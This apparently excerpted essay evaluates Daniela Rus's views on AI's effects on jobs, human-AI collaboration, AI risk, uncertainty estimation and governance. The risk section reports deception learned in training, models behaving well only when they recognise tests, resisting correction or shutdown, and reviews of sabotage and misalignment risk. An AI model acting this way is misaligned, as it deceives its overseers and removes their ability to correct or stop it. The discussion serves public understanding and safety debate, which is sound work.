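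The argument also leaves out that the employer usually decides what happens to the time a machine frees. Suppose ten clerks each spend 40 percent of their time on a task that software takes over. The employer can keep all ten and give them better work, or get the old output from six. If the clerks' other tasks don't change, all ten will keep their jobs only if demand for that work rises by two-thirds. The figures on computers don't settle this, because many jobs can be created overall while the people who lost theirs do badly. Kean also asked whether the 19 million new jobs were good ones.

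The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has pressed this point for years. He and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation reduces the demand for labour in the tasks it takes over, and that workers recover only if productivity rises enough or new tasks appear for them. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that companies choose which technology to develop and often choose the kind that cuts wages, unless workers or governments push back. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites supporting historical evidence from David Autor and colleagues that inventions that extend workers' abilities have created new occupations, but that in recent decades the demand they added has not kept up with what automation removed. Rus asks for policy to help displaced workers, while Acemoglu would also want policy to influence which machines companies build.

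### Do people and machines together beat either alone?

Rus's main evidence for partnership between people and machines is a cancer study. In 2017 she said that an AI system examining images of lymph nodes had an error rate of 7.5 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for human pathologists and 0.5 percent for the two together. The 2024 book repeats the figures and explains that the machine prompted the professional to look more closely at certain scans.

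In the original experiment, however, reported in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), the human figure comes from one pathologist, who reviewed the slides without prompting from the system. The researchers combined the pathologist's judgements with the system's afterwards. The percentages measure how often a reader would rate a healthy slide as more suspicious than a cancerous one, which is not an ordinary error rate. The 49 cancerous and 80 healthy slides form 3,920 pairs, and combining the judgements reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from the equivalent of about 132 to 20.

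The gain was still real, because the system and the pathologist tended to make different mistakes and each could correct the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports the same effect in a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, where mixed groups did better than doctors or AI systems alone. But in the lymph-node example, a machine working alone had nearly matched the team years before Rus and Mone repeated the example in 2024. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports that the best algorithm in the same competition, which ran until November 2016, scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 for the human–machine pair on the same scale.

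The wider evidence is less favourable to human-AI teams. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations, which reflect how much individual results vary. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, it fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

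Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again gained from AI, by 0.53, and the combinations again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the work, which supports Rus, who imagines teachers and lawyers using AI this way. This is a correlation across experiments, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

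Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) add detail on who benefits in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell cancerous moles from harmless ones, and 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. The table compares their results with those from two tasks in an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite. The AI was equally accurate on those two tasks.

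| Task (percent correct, rounded) | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Cancerous or harmless mole (public) | 70 | 83 | 76 |
| Naming a skin disease, first choice (doctors) | 12 | 79 | 33 |

Only the bird-watchers, who were already better than the machine, did better with its help than it did alone. Xu and colleagues chose images that the AI would get right about four times in five, so its scores in the last two rows don't show how it would do in a clinic. But on those images, both groups would have scored higher by copying the AI's answer every time.

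Copying an AI's advice can also do harm. When a language model explained the advice, correct advice raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. At those rates, the advice would do more harm than good if the AI were wrong more than about 39 percent of the time. The doctors resisted wrong advice much better, which is good evidence for Rus's picture of an expert using AI as a tool. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the researchers suggest users commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

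Rus is therefore right that AI usually makes people better at a task. Her stronger claim, that a person working with AI outperforms AI alone, holds mainly for tasks that people still do better than AI, and there are fewer of these each year. Employers may still keep people for other reasons, including legal responsibility and parts of a job that no experiment measures.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

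The best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into fifths by how much language models could affect their tasks. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and employment grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth. So far, this fits Rus's expectation that jobs will change without disappearing.

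Workers aged 22 to 25 have done worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. That leaves the exposed group 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

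The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. The outcome Rus hopes for is happening in some jobs, but in others there are fewer jobs for beginners. This could eventually weaken her argument, because people often learn the "higher-level work" she wants to free them for by doing the routine work first.

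Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and closely followed interest rates. In over 10 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that rates don't explain why it particularly affects young workers and automated jobs.

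Both sides have a point. Unemployment claims miss many new graduates, who often aren't eligible, and the LinkedIn job records end in December 2024, so neither source can explain the later widening. But the early start weakens the case that ChatGPT alone is to blame. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed: studies in Denmark and the US found no clear effect on total employment, while a British study found that exposed firms had slowed junior hiring.

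Better data would have to come from inside companies. A large employer could introduce an AI tool in randomly chosen offices first, then record which tasks it took over, what staff did with the time, and how many beginners each office hired. The choice should be random because firms that adopt AI early differ from others. Researchers could then use tax records to track the young people who would once have got those jobs. If Rus is right, offices with the tool will move staff to better work, and within a few years the beginners they didn't hire will be earning as much in other jobs, many of them new. If those offices produce the same output with fewer juniors, and the people they didn't hire are still earning less five years later, Acemoglu's doubts will look justified.

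## Rus on AI risk, trustworthy AI and policy

In her September 2017 talk, Rus also addressed people who worry about Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. She explained in six steps why she did not share their fear:

1. AI is a tool, and like other tools it is neither good nor bad in itself.
2. Existing systems are narrow. Google's AlphaGo played Go brilliantly but could not play chess, or even Go on a bigger board.
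3. Researchers have "no real idea" how to get from narrow AI to general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across a broad range of cognitive tasks.
4. Experts generally agree that general AI is decades away from being a worry.
5. The worst case can't happen overnight.
6. People should therefore agree on "concrete benchmarks" that tell them when to worry, and "hit the brakes" if those signs appear.

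The last two steps matter most. If there will be plenty of warning and someone can stop, being wrong about the date does little harm.

### The forecast since 2017

AI stopped being narrow sooner than Rus expected. In December 2017, three months after the talk, the makers of AlphaGo announced AlphaZero, a single learning method that mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, though it trained a separate network for each. Today one language model can write software, translate and draft a contract. Rus had also expected that AI would not outthink humanity because it lacked creativity, including the ability to combine unfamiliar ideas. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step,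 and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rus had thought this kind of work was out of AI's reach. Her doubts about robots' fine motor skills have held up much better.

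Not knowing how to build general AI was weak evidence that it would take a long time. Google researchers had published the transformer in June 2017, before Rus spoke. In a July 2026 interview, NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, she called its invention the critical moment for today's chatbots. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes to cite a similar case from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

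Rus did report expert opinion fairly. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023, the date had moved from about 2061 to 2047. But a problem can be decades away and still be worth worrying about now, and the median researcher in 2016 also gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Russell compares the problem to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. When to start work depends on how long preparations take, as well as on the date of impact.

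### From Skynet to "super villains"

Rus later paid much more attention to what people might do with AI. *The Mind's Mirror*, her 2024 book with Mone, devotes the last of its three parts, "Stewardship", to the technology's dangers and how to address them. The dangers include deepfakes, false stories, biased data, breaches of privacy and hacking. One technical remedy is data distillation, which builds a new dataset from the common patterns in an existing one, so that a model can learn without the original records. The book also recommends federal oversight of AI development and a requirement to tell consumers when AI has generated content.

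Reviewers mostly liked the book's balance. Publishers Weekly called its assessment "rosy" but welcomed it as a corrective to doomsaying, and Kirkus Reviews thought the book had something for both enthusiasts and sceptics. In his review, *Navigating the Perils and Promise of AI*, Michael Groen, a retired Marine general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found the book too pessimistic, if anything. He considered many of the dangers it lists very speculative, or likely to become manageable as the industry matures. He was more persuaded by its case for teaching business leaders, doctors and regulators how AI works.

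In a July 2025 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025), Rus grouped the risks of AI by when they arise. She said privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks are already happening. For the medium term, she was unsure what would happen to jobs and whether people would lose their expertise. Her long-term risks were damage to the climate and "loss of human agency". She spent the most time on criminals, whom she calls "super villains". In one case, scammers used AI-generated video to impersonate a company's chief executive on a live call and persuaded an employee to transfer millions of dollars.

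A year later, when the NOVA interviewer asked about the dangers of increasingly capable machines, she again said that AI is a tool and that villains could misuse it. Her worst physical example was a hacker who takes over a car's controls so that when the driver brakes, the car turns right. She described a meeting her group held in 2015, at the start of its self-driving research, where engineers, philosophers, ethicists and science-fiction writers listed everything that could go wrong. She wants builders to do this early so they can design in guardrails from the beginning.

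Her view of misuse has therefore changed, but she has hardly changed her view of loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and people can't stop it. She did not discuss superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, on either occasion. "Loss of human agency" might cover it, but the phrase could also describe people letting software make too many of their decisions. In 2026 she still expected transformers to hit a ceiling, because they learn statistics and have no built-in model of physics. If she is right, superintelligence is less urgent. But the forecast resembles her 2017 list of things AI couldn't do, and AI could do some of them in less than a decade.

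She also talks less about brakes than she did in her 2017 talk. In 2025 she defined stewardship as guiding innovation wisely and added that "it's not about slowing innovation". The two positions are consistent if braking is only for emergencies, but that approach relies heavily on recognising an emergency.

### Warning signs and brakes

AI companies have written benchmarks of roughly the kind Rus wanted. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to specific abilities in its models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define when a model's risks would become intolerable. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a vague threshold can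 improve it, but a threshold is less useful as a warning if a company can change it when its models get close.

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is written down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This threshold is especially important for Rus's argument because AI that speeds up AI research also shortens the time between a warning and the danger.

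In a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether models might act on goals their developers never intended. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated a similar risk "very low" in October 2025, but by August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low".

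Anthropic also lists two ways the worst case might come suddenly. A model's abilities and tendencies might change abruptly as it grows. Models may also recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that behaves well only during tests would show no warning sign.

There is some evidence that companies can slow down. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. That supports Rus's view, although the companies acted voluntarily and after the incidents had happened. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until they do, it will be hard to agree on a benchmark for the danger that worries people most.

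It is much less clear that anyone could stop a company that wanted to continue. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell recalls the chief executive of an AI company telling him that no firm can leave the race on its own. The executive thought only government could end the race, and expected that to take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Outside evaluators can't stop a company either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised them access like an employee's, but SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission have a dangerous general-purpose model withdrawn from the European market, but a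 company could still train and use the model elsewhere.

### A tool or a new species?

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, rejects the first step of Rus's argument. In an October 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he accepts that AI built to cure cancer or prevent traffic accidents is a tool, but argues that superintelligence would be more like a new species. He says people keep tigers in cages because people are smarter, and a much smarter machine could outmanoeuvre people in ways they couldn't foresee. Asked whether someone could just pull the plug, he replies that nobody can unplug a heat-seeking missile chasing their plane.

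The missile is a poor example because it does what the person who fired it wanted. Russell makes a better argument, that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to avoid being turned off, because a machine that is off can't fetch the coffee or do anything else. This requires no malice or consciousness, only a goal and enough understanding to recognize obstacles to it. In Synapse's *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026), Russell describes the industry's bet on superintelligence as suicidal.

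Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, worries most about agents, AI systems that make and carry out plans. Because training rewards an agent for results, it can also reward deception that works. An agent that understood its situation might then behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. If Bengio is right, the warning signs could fade as the danger grows, the opposite of what Rus assumes.

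All three men signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and the one-sentence statement that May that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also signed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Tegmark agrees with Rus that society can hold back a technology, but he would act before the danger appears, while she would wait for a sign of it. His example is human cloning, which scientists and the public rejected before anyone had done it, even though it could have been very profitable.

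Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the species comparison is the mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They want serious institutional reform and defences centred on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. Making AI pursue the right goals is only one part of their plan.

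This is close to Rus's position and gives a better reason for expecting time to react, since hospitals, courts and factories do adopt new technology slowly. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because an AI system can break into the computers of a company that hasn't adopted it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that both the panic and the hype about AI rest on metaphors that mislead lawmakers. That could apply to "tool" as much as to "species", because an AI agent, unlike a hammer, constantly has to decide how to carry out instructions.

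The disagreement is about whether dangerous behaviour will show up clearly while people can still correct it, and whether the methods that made aircraft and medicines safer, such as testing, regulation and learning from accidents, will work on a system that might hide its faults. Rus's confidence depends on both being true. Bengio and Russell think those methods could fail even if general AI arrives slowly.

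### Models that know when they might be wrong

Rus's main technical answer to AI's risks is trustworthy AI. She wants people to be able to explain and check what a model does, and the model to signal when it is likely to be wrong. In 2021 she founded Themis AI with two former members of her laboratory, Alexander Amini and Elaheh Ahmadi, to work on such signals. *End-to-End Robust and Trustworthy AI Solutions* (Amini, 2022) describes the company's aim as building models that don't spread bias and that reliably report their uncertainty.

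One standard way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and see how far they disagree. Suppose five models estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the true distance is 20 metres each time:

| Scene | Five estimates (metres) | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.1, 19.8, 20.0, 20.3, 19.8 | 20 | 0.2 |
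| Snow, which the models never saw in training | 12, 31, 20, 24, 13 | 20 | 7.1 |
| Tanker with a mirror finish | 40.1, 39.9, 40.0, 40.2, 39.8 | 40 | 0.1 |

The average is correct in the first two scenes, but only the spread shows that the estimate in snow is little better than a guess. An engineer could have the car slow down whenever the spread exceeds 2 metres, so that it would brake in the snow but not on the dry road.

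Disagreement measures what the models haven't learned. There is also noise in the data, such as blur in the camera image, and each model can learn to estimate that too. The two combine as follows:

total variance = average of the models' own noise variances + variance of their estimates

If each model estimates camera noise at 1 metre, the total variance in the snow is 1² + 7.1², or about 51, and its square root is again about 7.1 metres. Training on snowy roads could shrink the second term, but reducing the first would take a better camera.

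Running five models takes five times the computing power, which is a problem for a phone or a drone. In 2020 Amini, Rus and two colleagues published a method that trains a single network to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. Themis AI's product, Capsa, lets engineers add such methods to a model they already have. In *Capsa* (2023), Lolla, Elistratov, Rus and colleagues argue that earlier methods required too much re-engineering and were hard to combine. In MIT News' *Teaching AI models what they don't know*, the company reports work with telecom and oil and gas firms. Its head of technology suggests that a small model on a phone could do most tasks and send the ones it is unsure about to a server. This would help with the weaknesses of the small models Rus favours.

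Methods like these are good at detecting unfamiliar conditions, noisy sensors and groups of people who are scarce in the training data, but they miss errors that all the models share. With the tanker, all five models measure the distance to the car's own reflection, which appears twice as far away as the tanker, and they agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer. Rus says that Capsa can "offer guarantees that the model is working correctly", which is too strong. A statistical method can guarantee, for example, that 95 percent of its ranges will contain the true distance, but only if new scenes resemble the ones engineers used to set the ranges. Drivers most need the guarantee when conditions change, but it no longer holds then.

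Uncertainty estimates are also little help against Rus's super villains, because software that writes convincing scam messages can be confident and correct. They don't reveal when an agent understands the world well but has the wrong goal, either.

Russell has proposed using uncertainty for that problem as well. He wants machines to be unsure about what people want, and in 2016 he and three colleagues showed mathematically why this could lead a machine to let people switch it off. Suppose a machine calculates that its plan has a 70 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30 percent chance of losing the owner 20. Going ahead gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, and switching itself off gains 0. If the machine lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, the average gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, so the machine does best by leaving the switch alone. A machine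 that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by letting the owner decide, and the benefit is smaller if the owner often misjudges plans.

Bengio's proposal also depends on AI that judges its own uncertainty accurately. His "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own, would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and block it if the probability were too high. Both ideas suggest that Rus's research is relevant to catastrophic risk, but engineers would have to extend it from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about what people want and what an action would cause.

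### What Rus asks of governments

Rus has consistently asked governments to support research and teach the public about AI, in addition to the retraining and safety net she proposed in 2017. In the 2025 talk she said that AI was advancing faster than anyone could build effective governance, and called for "new ideas for coordination and collective responsibility". She wants governance to protect privacy, fairness and transparency while supporting innovation, and admits that these aims conflict. In 2026 she told NOVA that some problems have technical solutions, while others need social agreements and new or amended laws.

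Her proposals are sensible but mostly general. The most specific is the duty to disclose AI-generated content, which would work better on advertisers than on criminals, since a scammer who impersonates a chief executive won't label the video. Public education might help more against such scams, because an employee who knows about these fakes can call back on a known number. Federal oversight could mean anything from collecting reports to licensing models. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Tegmark makes a more definite request for an "FDA for AI". The FDA, a US agency, requires companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

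Rus has served on official bodies that made more detailed recommendations, but these were collective and don't show what she would have chosen alone. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called in June 2020, a few months after she joined, for a tenfold increase in federal spending on AI research over ten years. The Defense Innovation Board proposed five principles for military AI in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted them the next year. One principle requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is the kind of brake Rus described in 2017, though it covers only systems the Pentagon operates.
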